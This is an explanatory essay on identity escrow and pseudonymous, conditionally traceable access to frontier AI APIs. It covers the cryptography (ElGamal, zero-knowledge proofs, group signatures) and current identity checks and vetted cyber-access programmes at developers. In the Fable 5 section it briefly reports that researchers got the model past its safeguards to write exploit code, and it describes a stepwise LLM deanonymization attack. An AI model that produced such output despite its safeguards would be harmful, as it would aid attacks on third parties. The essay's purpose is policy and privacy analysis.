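# Escrowed identity for AI API users: pseudonymous access to frontier models with conditional unmasking

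## The parties, the aims and the basic terms

Identity escrow lets people use a service without telling it who they are, while a third party keeps the means to recover their names if something goes wrong. Cryptographers developed it in the 1990s with toll roads, car parks and chat rooms in mind. It could now be used to give people access to frontier AI models, the most capable available, whose developers increasingly ask customers to prove their identity.

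A developer that knows every user's name can close an offender's account and identify the offender to the police, but it also holds a named record of everything its customers have typed. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) describes real-name registration as a common condition of full access to large language models (LLMs). The paper quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on what a lawsuit could mean for a user's most sensitive chats: "we could be required to produce that." It also describes the opposite arrangement, in which a proxy company removes the sender's network address and other identifying data before passing on prompts. A developer that serves only such customers has no name to give investigators if one of them uses the model to break into a hospital's network.

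Kilian and Petrank, in *Identity Escrow*, blamed this kind of dilemma on all-or-nothing access control. A gatekeeper who cannot learn more later will ask for everything at the start. In their example, the owner of a parking garage ordinarily needs to know only that a driver is authorised to enter, but if someone is murdered there, the owner and the public have good reason to want to know who was inside. They proposed two tiers of identification. The driver shows the garage only what ordinary business requires, and the garage cannot learn the driver's fuller identity unless a separate third party agrees to recover it.

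### One request, from enrolment to unmasking

Alice is a programmer who pays to use a model through its API, the interface that lets her software send it requests. Before she starts, she shows her passport to an identity checker, perhaps a bank or a specialist company. The checker files her name next to a registration number and gives her a credential, a signed digital certificate that stays on her computer.

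When Alice sends a prompt, her software attaches a proof that she holds a valid credential. It also attaches her registration number, encrypted so that only the trace party can read it, and a proof that the encrypted number is hers. The developer checks the proofs, answers the prompt and keeps the attachment in its logs. The developer can read the prompt but does not know that Alice sent it, or that she also sent yesterday's request.

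Almost always, nothing more happens. But if the developer finds months later that one request produced code for an attack on a hospital, it sends the trace party the attachment from that request, along with its evidence. If the case meets the agreed conditions, the trace party decrypts the number, the identity checker looks up the name, and the authorities learn that the request came from Alice's credential. If it does not, the trace party refuses, and the developer still cannot read the encrypted number.

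Kilian and Petrank described the same four parties under other names: the identifier (Alice), the issuer (the identity checker), the verifier (the developer) and the escrow agent (the trace party). They wanted the escrow agent to stay dormant, and suggested keeping its hardware in a bank vault until it was needed. A dormant agent is harder to compromise, and it cannot search people's activity on its own, because the verifier has to bring it a case. They also required that Alice be unable to submit meaningless data as her encrypted identity, and that the escrow agent be unable to impersonate her even after unmasking her.

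One of Kilian and Petrank's designs has a practical weakness. The escrow agent recovers only a number, which the issuer must match to a person, so if the issuer refuses or has gone out of business, nobody can identify the user. The issuer could avoid this by regularly sending the agent its updated list of names. Kilian and Petrank thought some applications would be better off without this fix, because requiring the issuer's cooperation gives the user a second layer of protection.

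### Anonymity, unlinkability and pseudonymity

*A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) defines a person as anonymous if an observer cannot sufficiently identify them within a set of people, called the anonymity set. If any of 10,000 enrolled customers could have sent Alice's request, her anonymity set has 10,000 members. If the request is in Icelandic and only four of those customers write Icelandic, the set shrinks to four. The set depends on what the observer knows, and since observers do not normally forget, the set for a given request can shrink over time but not grow.

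Unlinkability means that an observer cannot tell whether two things are related. For two messages, Pfitzmann and Hansen say the probability that both came from the same sender should be close to one divided by the number of senders. If a developer has 10,000 equally active customers and sees one request on Monday and another on Tuesday, it should put the chance that the same customer sent both at about 1 in 10,000.

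Pseudonymity means only using an identifier in place of a real name. "Customer 4471" is a pseudonym even if the developer keeps Alice's card details beside it. How much a pseudonym hides depends on how widely its holder uses it. Pfitzmann and Hansen's scale runs from an identifier that follows a person everywhere, such as a social security number or a mobile phone number, to one that the holder uses for a single transaction. A scoped pseudonym falls between these. Alice might keep one with one developer all Tuesday and get a new one on Wednesday.

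Long-lived pseudonyms have become much weaker. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) used publicly available models to link pseudonymous accounts to real people or to each other. It concluded that persistent usernames give no meaningful protection, and that the risk rises with every small detail a user posts. The paper studied online accounts rather than prompts, but a developer that keeps years of prompts under one pseudonym has the same kind of material.

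Identity escrow requires more than the usual confidentiality of an internet connection, because it must also hide the sender's identity from the recipient. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) uses the term "identity confidentiality" for the case where only the recipient can identify the sender.

### The cryptographic tools

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys: anyone can lock a message with the public key, and only the holder of the private key can unlock it. Alice locks her registration number with the trace party's public key. One of Kilian and Petrank's designs uses the ElGamal scheme, which does its arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime *p*. Everyone knows *p* and a base *g*. The trace party picks a secret *X* and publishes *Y* = *g*^*X*. To encrypt a number *M*, Alice picks a fresh random *r* and sends two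 values:

*A* = *g*^*r* and *B* = *M* · *Y*^*r*

The trace party computes *B* / *A*^*X*. This gives back *M*, because *Y*^*r* and *A*^*X* are both equal to *g*^(*Xr*).

Toy numbers show why the random *r* matters. Let *p* = 23, *g* = 4 and *X* = 3, so that *Y* = 18. If Alice's registration number is 9, she sends (3, 13) when *r* = 4 and (12, 4) when *r* = 5. Both decrypt to 9. Without the fresh randomness she would send the same pair every time, and her encrypted identity would itself become a permanent serial number by which the developer could link her requests. (A real *p* has hundreds of digits.)

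A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The identity checker signs Alice's credential, and the developer can confirm the signature without contacting the checker. But if Alice showed the signed credential itself, the developer would see the same string each time and could use it to link her requests.

She avoids this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the developer that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. Without showing her credential, Alice can prove that she holds one signed by the checker. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a non-interactive form, in which the prover needs no input from the verifier. Alice's software can therefore attach the proof to an ordinary request.

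Threshold decryption divides the private key among several holders. If a court, a regulator and a civil-liberties group each hold a share and decryption requires any two of the three, none of them can unmask Alice alone.

Kilian and Petrank sketched a scheme that combines encryption, signatures and zero-knowledge proofs directly. The issuer signs a statement that Alice is a member. Alice encrypts the statement and its signature with the escrow agent's public key, then proves in zero knowledge that decryption would reveal a validly signed statement of membership. The agent only has to have published a key, and need not know that the system exists until someone asks it to unmask a user. Kilian and Petrank considered this scheme completely impractical with general-purpose proofs. The efficient designs in their paper drew instead on group signatures, which let any member sign on behalf of a group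 and let a manager identify the signer. They asked readers to imagine the words "Well, it sure looks to us that..." before every security claim in the paper.

### Four aims of accountability

People who want AI users to be "accountable" may want different things. Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues point out in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* that the word has no standard definition, even in computer science. Some systems require everyone to have a known, lasting identity. Others keep people anonymous and expose only those who break the rules, which is roughly the idea of identity escrow.

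*Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) defines accountability more broadly. Someone is accountable for obeying a rule if, whenever they break it, there is some chance that they are or could be punished, meaning left worse off than if they had complied. Nobody has to know who they are. One example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who bids more than the item is worth to them risks winning it at a loss, even if no one else ever learns that they overbid.

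For a frontier developer, accountability has at least four aims: excluding ineligible users, limiting usage volume, permanently banning offenders, and identifying offenders to the authorities.

Exclusion happens before any service, as when a developer has to turn away people on a sanctions list. Alice can prove that she is not on the list without giving her name, which *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) offers as an example of what a redesigned identity system could do. It also notes that current know-your-customer and anti-money-laundering rules require people to expose their full identities, so for now the obstacle to such a proof may be legal rather than technical.

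A provider can count requests, and so limit their volume, without knowing users' names. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal for anonymous payment, a user deposits $100 in digital currency and makes 500 queries to a model. The provider receives 500 valid, paid requests but cannot tell that they came from the same depositor. Commercial identity checkers are also interested in this kind of metering. Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) describes an age-checking system that bills for each check without letting the company see which website the check was for.

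A lasting ban is harder to enforce. The developer can refuse the credential behind an abusive request without learning whose it is, but the ban means little if the offender can enrol again. The identity checker therefore has to recognise returning applicants and stop them from enrolling again with a clean record. The checker needs a name at enrolment, but nobody needs to connect that name to the abusive request. The effectiveness of a ban thus depends on how firmly the system ties people to their pseudonyms. *Open vs. Closed Systems for Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2014) surveys the possible relationships between people and their identities in a system.

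Identifying an offender to the authorities is the only one of the four aims that always requires someone to connect a pseudonym to a person, since police need to know whom to question. Pfitzmann and Hansen give this job to "identity brokers", who check a person's civil identity, vouch for the pseudonym and agree to reveal the holder in defined circumstances. In some cases, they write, a user can instead attach money to a pseudonym to cover claims against it. A deposit could pay for a damaged server, but it would not help investigators find someone who is planning another attack.

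The distinction matters because any system that can unmask attackers can also unmask everyone else who has enrolled. A developer that mainly wants to keep out sanctioned customers or stop bulk misuse would take on that risk for little benefit.

### Name, link and content

A developer normally sees who sent a request, which other requests the same person sent, and what the request contains. A system can hide one of these while exposing another. Identity escrow can hide the sender's name and the link between requests, but the developer still sees the content.

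Hiding the link between requests matters because requests that reveal little on their own can identify someone together. Alice might ask about a rare illness on Monday, a planning dispute in her village on Tuesday and the wording of her CV on Wednesday. But unlinkability also makes misuse harder for a developer to detect. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* describes an attack built from summarising, searching and ranking, tasks that look harmless one at a time, and is pessimistic that AI companies could detect and block such attacks. A developer that cannot tell that the steps came from one customer is even less likely to detect them. A pseudonym that lasts for a day would let the developer link that day's requests, but would give Alice less privacy.

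The content of a message can undo the other protections. Pfitzmann and Hansen base their definitions on the assumption that an observer learns nothing about the sender from the message itself, and they warn that style, favourite phrases and repeated mistakes can link messages. Pham and colleagues tested this on real prompts by comparing anonymised conversations with earlier ones whose writers were known. They matched at least one anonymised conversation to the right person for about 50–75% of coding-agent users and up to about 10% of general chat users. At the same setting, they wrongly matched 10% of users who had no earlier conversations on file. The coding result comes from only about 30 users, but Alice, as a programmer, is in the more exposed group.

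## How AI developers check identity today

Alice would meet a simpler arrangement if she signed up with OpenAI or Anthropic in late 2026. Either company may ask her for a government ID and a selfie, then link the result to the account she uses to send prompts. Whether they ask depends mostly on which models and features she wants and whether her account has already attracted suspicion.

### Documents and selfies

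OpenAI introduced an identity check for API customers in April 2025, soon after announcing that it would remove the accounts of certain users from China and North Korea. Before an organisation could use the most advanced models, someone there had to present a government ID from a supported country. Each ID could verify only one organisation in any 90-day period, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

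OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each person to verifying one account or organisation, with no 90-day window, and anyone who tries to verify more may lose access. This makes it harder for a banned customer to return with the same passport.

OpenAI may also check the business itself. It can ask for the legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents and intended use of OpenAI's models, and compare them with public registers. An applicant who fails keeps any existing access, but OpenAI will not give details of the decision or manually override it.

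Ordinary ChatGPT users mostly encounter identity checks as age checks. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether each consumer account belongs to someone under 18 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Users can confirm their age through Persona, a commercial identity checker, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI says that Persona deletes what the user submits, and that OpenAI receives only confirmation that the person is an adult and some information about their age, such as a date of birth. This is fairly close to an escrow system, because the identity checker sees the document and the developer receives a fact drawn from it. But that fact is tied to an account, which already links all the conversations held on it.

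Anthropic also uses Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the triggers for a check broadly: access to certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity" checks, and other safety and compliance measures. In June 2026 a company spokesman described a narrower use, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). He said a privacy policy taking effect on 8 July concerned a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that the check would let them appeal. The policy covers a scan of the ID document, a selfie and a facial geometry template (a set of measurements of the face). Anthropic now also uses the check to admit people to its cybersecurity programme.

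Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic can open the verification records on Persona's platform when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy or store the images itself.

Anthropic can therefore trace a prompt to an account, and the account to a verification record, without the agreement of an independent trace party. Keeping the images at Persona limits what a thief could take from Anthropic's servers, but it does not hide Alice's identity from Anthropic.

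Both companies require a physical document and refuse mobile driving licences and other digital IDs. For now, this excludes the documents best suited to sharing only some of the holder's details. A digital licence can let its holder confirm an age without giving an address, whereas a photograph of a plastic card shows everything printed on it.

### Vetted access for cyber and biology work

A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find a flaw in the hospital's software and write code that exploits it. Checking a passport does little to show whether someone should get this help, so OpenAI and Anthropic relax their models' refusals for customers whose work they have vetted.

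In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at exploiting software flaws for wide release, to about 40 organisations. OpenAI was meanwhile adding tiers to its own programme, giving users who passed stronger verification access to stronger capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Both companies now run tiered programmes. OpenAI's is called Daybreak, and Anthropic set out its current tiers in *Cyber Verification Program* in October 2026. Several of these tiers cover penetration testing, or attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

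| Tier | Who can apply | Work covered | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, testing of patches | For individuals: identity check, paid plan, physical security key |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |
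| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of reported flaws | Identity or business check, description of the applicant's security work |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Proof of professional standing, staff background checks |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing of critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |

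Much of the vetting concerns a customer's role. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. Anthropic also asks for public information about the firm's services and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. An escrow credential that replaced this process would have to record the tester's employer and approved tier as well as a hidden name, and stop working when the tester changed jobs.

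The programmes also try to ensure that only the person who passed the checks can use the access. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to register a physical security key. The secret inside it cannot be copied to another device, so a passkey saved on a phone does not qualify. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys even in its lowest tier. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell or share access. Anthropic will approve some services that security firms run for their clients, but not yet products that let those clients prompt the model.

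Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. It has also limited the programme on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated warnings. Identity escrow would fit awkwardly with this monitoring, because unlinkable requests could hide an unauthorised attack that a tester built up in small steps.

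Verification also goes wrong. After a technical fault in its process, OpenAI withdrew Daybreak Blue from the affected individuals and told them by email that they had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. A developer serving pseudonymous customers could reject the faulty credentials, but it would have to ask the identity checker to contact the people who held them.

OpenAI similarly asks those seeking access for biology research for a verifiable identity, an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, according to its *Trusted access for biology research*. Since September 2026, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life-science research, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*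 explains that a subscription alone does not give access, and that academic laboratories at American universities apply by a separate route with its own checks.

### Identifiers that only the customer can resolve

Many people reach a model through someone else's product, and the model's developer has never checked who they are. Suppose Alice builds a chemistry tutoring app with 2,000 users on OpenAI's API. If one user keeps asking how to make a nerve agent, OpenAI sees the requests coming from Alice's account. Under the policy OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, it first returns an error and sends her a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off her whole organisation.

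Alice can attach an optional "safety identifier" to each request, a string that stays the same across one user's requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends making it by hashing the user's email address or internal account number. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can run the function backwards to recover the text. If OpenAI finds a serious violation, it can block that one identifier without affecting her other 1,999 users. OpenAI says it may use these blocks where it sees suspicious biological or chemical activity, and it currently cannot reverse them.

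Anthropic's API has a similar field, called `user_id`. Anthropic tells customers to fill it with a hash or other opaque identifier, never a name, email address or phone number, and says it may use the field to help detect abuse.

Companies that pass requests between apps and AI developers use the same idea. OpenRouter, which offers many developers' models through one API, uses the customer's label for a user to create a hashed identity and never forwards the original label, according to OpenRouter's *User tracking*. If the customer supplies no label, all its users share one identity, and any block on that identity would presumably affect all of them.

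This is a simple form of identity escrow in which Alice is both the identity checker and the trace party. The developer sees a pseudonym, and only Alice can match it to a person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* presents this ability to trace activity to an individual user as a benefit to the customer. If OpenAI reports that the user behind one identifier asked about nerve agents, Alice can look up the account and decide what to do next, unless a court or her contract requires a particular response.

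But this arrangement has none of the guarantees in Kilian and Petrank's design. Nothing proves that the identifier belongs to a real user, or that Alice knows who that user is. She may have only a throwaway email address. She could give a blocked user a new identifier, deliberately or because the user opened a second account, and OpenAI has to ask its customers to prevent this. The arrangement also lacks what cryptographers call non-frameability, because Alice could attach an innocent user's identifier to an offender's request and OpenAI would have no way to tell.

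The pseudonym is also weak if Alice hashes email addresses without adding anything secret. Anyone with a list of a billion addresses can hash them all in seconds on a modern graphics card and look for matches. OpenAI, or a thief who stole its logs, could recover many users' addresses this way. A person would also have the same identifier in any other app that hashed addresses the same way. Alice can avoid both problems by mixing a secret key into the hash, or by giving each user a random string and keeping the list that matches strings to people. Even then, OpenAI could still link everything that one user asked through Alice's app.

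Anthropic has begun testing a fuller record, described in *Create User Profile*, that lets a platform register each of its users and attach a profile to their requests. The profile has optional fields for a real name, country, account status, and hashes of the name and email address. It also records whether the user has clearance for cyber work. Anthropic's *User Profiles* states that the company does not verify the details a platform supplies, but a platform can send a user a link to enrol in a programme. If the user enrols, Anthropic may then hold a checked identity instead of only an opaque string.

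### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, but Anthropic's systems could not determine users' nationality. Anthropic had released the models, two versions of the same one, on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners doing defensive security work. The export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

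Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did this because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Anthropic did not elaborate, but its ordinary checks suggest why. It had asked only some users for documents, and it accepted driving licences, which generally do not state the holder's citizenship. A user's internet address or billing country gives a rough location, but the directive depended on citizenship, so it covered a French engineer in California and exempted Americans abroad. For business customers, checking the person who opened the account would not have identified everyone using it, because people of several nationalities may share a company's account and the company's product may pass on requests from thousands of strangers.

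With a credential that proved a user's nationality without revealing their name, Anthropic could have answered the government's question for each request. But this would have helped only users who had enrolled before 12 June, because no identity checker could have examined the documents of all Anthropic's users that evening.

The dispute was about the model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

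On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic promised in return to watch for security problems and fix them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about any malicious use it found. None of the reported terms required Anthropic to check users' nationality.

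The episode still gives developers a reason to collect more information. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls, and told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls that establish users' nationality. A company with this information could keep serving Americans under a similar order. With ordinary document checks, it would record nationality by adding a citizenship field to the named record it already holds.

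### From cloud providers to model users

Proposals to require KYC in AI first focused on companies that rent out computing power. US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, borrowed the idea of KYC from banking. It proposed that cloud providers verify customers whose use of computing power passed a high threshold, keep records on them and report risky cases to the government. The threshold would have exempted almost all customers, because very few rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

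The Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to identify foreign customers by collecting their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The department had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the executive order that called for the reports on AI training. He left in place the order behind the identity checks, which he had signed at the end of his first term.

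Neither proposal was aimed at people like Alice, who rents no chips and only sends prompts. The argument for checking her is that some misuse needs no training run. Someone attacking a hospital can use an existing model and might need only a few hundred requests, fewer than an ordinary programmer sends in a week. A threshold based on volume would flag the programmer but not the attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic instead base their checks on capability, requiring vetting for help with exploits but no special clearance for everyday coding help.

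This seems to me the strongest case for KYC, because it limits the most intrusive checks to a small group of customers with professional reasons to accept them. The case weakens as powerful capabilities spread to general-purpose models. The June directive covered a model Anthropic had released to the public, and applying it user by user would have required establishing the nationality of everyone who wanted access.

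### What happens when the documents leak

Every check of this kind leaves someone holding copies of identity documents, at least for a while. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had compromised its outside customer support company, and that government ID photographs of about 70,000 users might have been exposed. Those users had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. In June 2026 Anthropic described much the same use for its own check, though a specialist company collects and holds the images.

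Specialist identity checkers have had security failures too. In June 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that login details belonging to AU10TIX, whose clients had included TikTok, Uber and X, had been exposed online for more than a year. The login details gave access to a system containing links to people's identity documents. AU10TIX said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the data.

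AI developers' other suppliers also hold information that can identify their customers. OpenAI disclosed in November 2025 that an attacker had taken data from Mixpanel, a company it used to analyse traffic to its API website. The data included API customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. It did not include prompts or identity documents, but a scammer could use it to target those customers with fake messages from OpenAI.

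Victims of such leaks can change a stolen password in a minute and replace a passport in a few weeks, but they cannot change their face or date of birth.

Identity escrow would not remove this risk, because Alice would still have to show her passport to an identity checker. But once the checker had issued her credential, it could delete the image and store only her name, her registration number and whatever it needs to recognise her if she applies again. A thief who stole that file would learn that Alice had enrolled. To find out what she had asked a model, the thief would also need the developer's logs and the trace party's key.

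## Group signatures and traceable signatures

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991 using the example of an office printer. The printer should accept jobs only from its own department, without identifying who sent them. If someone used it too much, the director should be able to find out whom to bill. Kilian and Petrank's identity escrow, published in 1998, applied the same idea to controlling access to buildings and services.

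In Kilian and Petrank's garage example, a driver proves membership in a live exchange with the gate. A group signature puts this proof in a string tied to one message, which anyone can check later. This suits an AI developer, which may have to show the trace party, months after an attack, that an enrolled customer signed the prompt used in it and not a harmless one.

Chaum and van Heyst's simplest scheme used only ordinary signatures. An authority gives each member a private list of signing keys and publishes all the matching public keys in random order. A member signs each message with an unused key from her list, and only the authority knows whose key it is. But if 10,000 API customers each sent 500 requests a day, the published list would have to grow by five million keys daily. The authority would also know everyone's private keys and could sign in anyone's name. Later designs give each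 member one reusable key, part of which only she knows.

### From joining to judging

*Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, 2003) gave the first rigorous definitions of group signatures, for groups whose membership never changes. A 2004 sequel with the same main title, by Bellare, Shi and Zhang, extended the definitions to groups that people can join at any time. The sequel's model, set out in full in *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues), has five main steps.

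| Step | Who carries it out | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| Join | Alice and the identity checker | The checker learns her name and adds her to a register, but does not learn her full signing key |
| Sign | Alice | Nobody else takes part |
| Verify | The developer | An enrolled member signed this prompt, but not which one |
| Open | The trace party, using the register | Which member signed, with a proof to show others |
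| Judge | Anyone with the signature, the accusation and the proof | Whether the accusation is correct |

Before joining, Alice needs an ordinary signing key that is already tied to her name, such as one on a national identity card. In the scheme by Delerablée and Pointcheval (2006), in *Dynamic Fully Anonymous Short Group Signatures*, enrolment then takes four messages:

1. Alice picks a secret number *y* and sends the identity checker a value computed from it, with a proof that she did this correctly.
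2. The checker picks a number *x*, computes a certificate *A* from *x* and Alice's value, and sends her *A* with a proof of its own.
3. Alice signs *A* with her ordinary key and returns the signature.
4. The checker files that signature and sends her *x*, which completes her key.

Alice must sign for her key before she can get a working one, so she cannot later deny that certificate *A* is hers. The checker never learns *y*, so it cannot sign prompts as Alice.

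The judging step protects Alice from a dishonest trace party. The model requires the trace party to prove that she sent a request, so a court does not have to rely on the trace party's word alone. The court can check the proof against Alice's public key without holding any secret key.

### Encrypting an identity and proving it

The trace party can open a signature because it contains Alice's encrypted identity. ElGamal uses fresh random numbers for each encryption, so these ciphertexts don't link her requests. But encryption alone doesn't prevent cheating, as a small example shows, again using remainders after division by 23. The generator is 2 and the trace party's secret key is 7, so its public key is the remainder of 2^7 = 128, which is 13.

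Suppose Alice's identity number is 8. If she picks the random number 4, she sends:

(2^4, 8 · 13^4) = (16, 6)

With the random number 5, she sends:

(2^5, 8 · 13^5) = (9, 9)

The trace party opens the first pair by computing 16^7 = 18 and dividing 6 by 18. It opens the second by computing 9^7 = 4 and dividing 9 by 4. Both divisions give 8, because 8 · 18 leaves a remainder of 6 and 8 · 4 leaves a remainder of 9.

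But nothing here makes Alice encrypt her own number. She could encrypt 12, which belongs to another customer, or a number that belongs to nobody. The developer could not tell, and the trace party would find out only when it opened the pair, perhaps months after the attack on the hospital.

The developer could also cheat, because anyone can turn (16, 6) into (9, 9) by multiplying the first number by 2 and the second by 13, without knowing whose identity the pair encrypts. If the encrypted pair were the only evidence, the developer could take one from Alice's harmless requests, disguise it this way, attach it to a criminal request and ask the trace party to open it.

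Verifiable encryption prevents both kinds of cheating. Alice attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the ciphertext contains her registered identity, and the developer checks the proof before answering the prompt.

Such proofs use a pattern that also works with small numbers. Suppose Alice wants to show that she knows the random number 4 behind the value 16, without revealing it. She picks another random number, 3, and sends 2^3 = 8. The developer replies with a random challenge, say 6. Alice answers with 3 + 6 · 4 = 27, which she reduces to 5 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this system. The developer checks that 2^5 equals 8 · 16^6, and both sides come to 9. The 3 masks the 4 in her answer, and someone who did not know the 4 could not reliably answer an unpredictable challenge. (With only 11 possible challenges a cheat could get lucky, but real systems have more than 2^200.)

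To make this work without exchanging messages back and forth, Alice computes the challenge by hashing her prompt together with the values she would have sent. This technique, the Fiat-Shamir transform, turns the proof into a signature. If the developer attaches the proof to a different prompt, even one that differs by a comma, the challenge changes and the check fails.

A complete proof has to cover more than one random number. The 2003 construction by Bellare and colleagues resembles Kilian and Petrank's sketch but ties the proof to a particular prompt. Alice signs the prompt with a certified key, encrypts that signature along with her certificate and identity, and proves that the encrypted contents are valid and match the prompt. In an extension, the trace party can justify an accusation by publishing the decrypted contents and the randomness Alice used. The judge repeats the encryption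 and checks that the result matches Alice's ciphertext, just as anyone given "8, with random number 4" can recompute (16, 6). The trace party cannrecover that random number from a toy ElGamal ciphertext, so the extension needs a different encryption scheme.

This construction showed that very general cryptographic assumptions are enough to build a secure group signature but, like the earlier sketch, it was far too slow to use.

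### The Boneh-Boyen-Shacham scheme

*Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) presents a practical design, motivated partly by a planned US system in which cars would broadcast their speed and location to nearby vehicles. Each message needed a signature under 250 bytes that did not identify the car.

The identity checker picks a secret number γ and publishes *w* = *g*₂^γ. Alice's key is a pair (*A*, *x*) that satisfies:

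*A*^(*x*+γ) = *g*₁

In the toy system, if *g*₁ = 2, γ = 3 and *x* = 4, then *A*^7 = 2, so *A* = 3. At realistic sizes, only someone who knows γ can compute a valid pair (*A*, *x*). Security against forgery depends on the strong Diffie-Hellman assumption, which implies that even members who pool their keys cannot make a new pair.

The developer has to check a pair without knowing γ. For this the scheme uses a pairing, a function *e* that combines elements of two groups so that *e*(*u*^*a*, *v*^*b*) = *e*(*u*, *v*)^(*ab*). A pair is valid if:

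*e*(*A*, *w* · *g*₂^*x*) = *e*(*g*₁, *g*₂)

Alice sends the developer only an encrypted form of *A*, made with two fresh random numbers α and β and three public values *u*, *v* and *h*:

*T*₁ = *u*^α, *T*₂ = *v*^β, *T*₃ = *A* · *h*^(α+β)

The trace party holds two secret numbers, ξ₁ and ξ₂, chosen so that *u*^ξ₁ and *v*^ξ₂ both equal *h*. Raising *T*₁ to the power ξ₁ therefore gives *h*^α, and raising *T*₂ to the power ξ₂ gives *h*^β. Dividing both out of *T*₃ leaves Alice's certificate:

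*A* = *T*₃ / (*T*₁^ξ₁ · *T*₂^ξ₂)

The trace party then looks up *A* in the identity checker's register.

This encryption is more complicated than ElGamal because pairings can make ElGamal ciphertexts linkable. In the toy example, dividing (9, 9) by (16, 6) cancels Alice's identity and leaves (2, 13), the generator and the public key. In general, dividing two ciphertexts with the same content leaves the generator and the public key raised to the same power. In some groups, a pairing can detect this shared power however large the group is, so a developer could test whether two requests came from the same customer. The second random number prevents this. Delerablée and Pointcheval later used ElGamal again, in groups where the test is believed to be infeasible.

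The rest of the signature proves that Alice knows an *x* that fits the encrypted *A*. It consists of one challenge, computed from the prompt, and five answers of the same form as the 3 + 6 · 4 in the toy proof. The developer never sees *A* or *x*.

The basic version requires too much trust in the identity checker, which generates Alice's whole key and so could sign a criminal request in her name. Boneh and colleagues suggested adding a secret number that Alice chooses herself, and the four-message enrolment above does this.

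They also described how to remove a member. The checker publishes the banned member's key, and everyone else uses it to update their own. The update divides by the difference between the user's *x* and the banned member's. For the banned member this difference is zero, so the calculation fails. Every ban requires all other users to update their keys, which might be inconvenient for a developer with millions of customers. An alternative is to send a revocation list only to those who check signatures.

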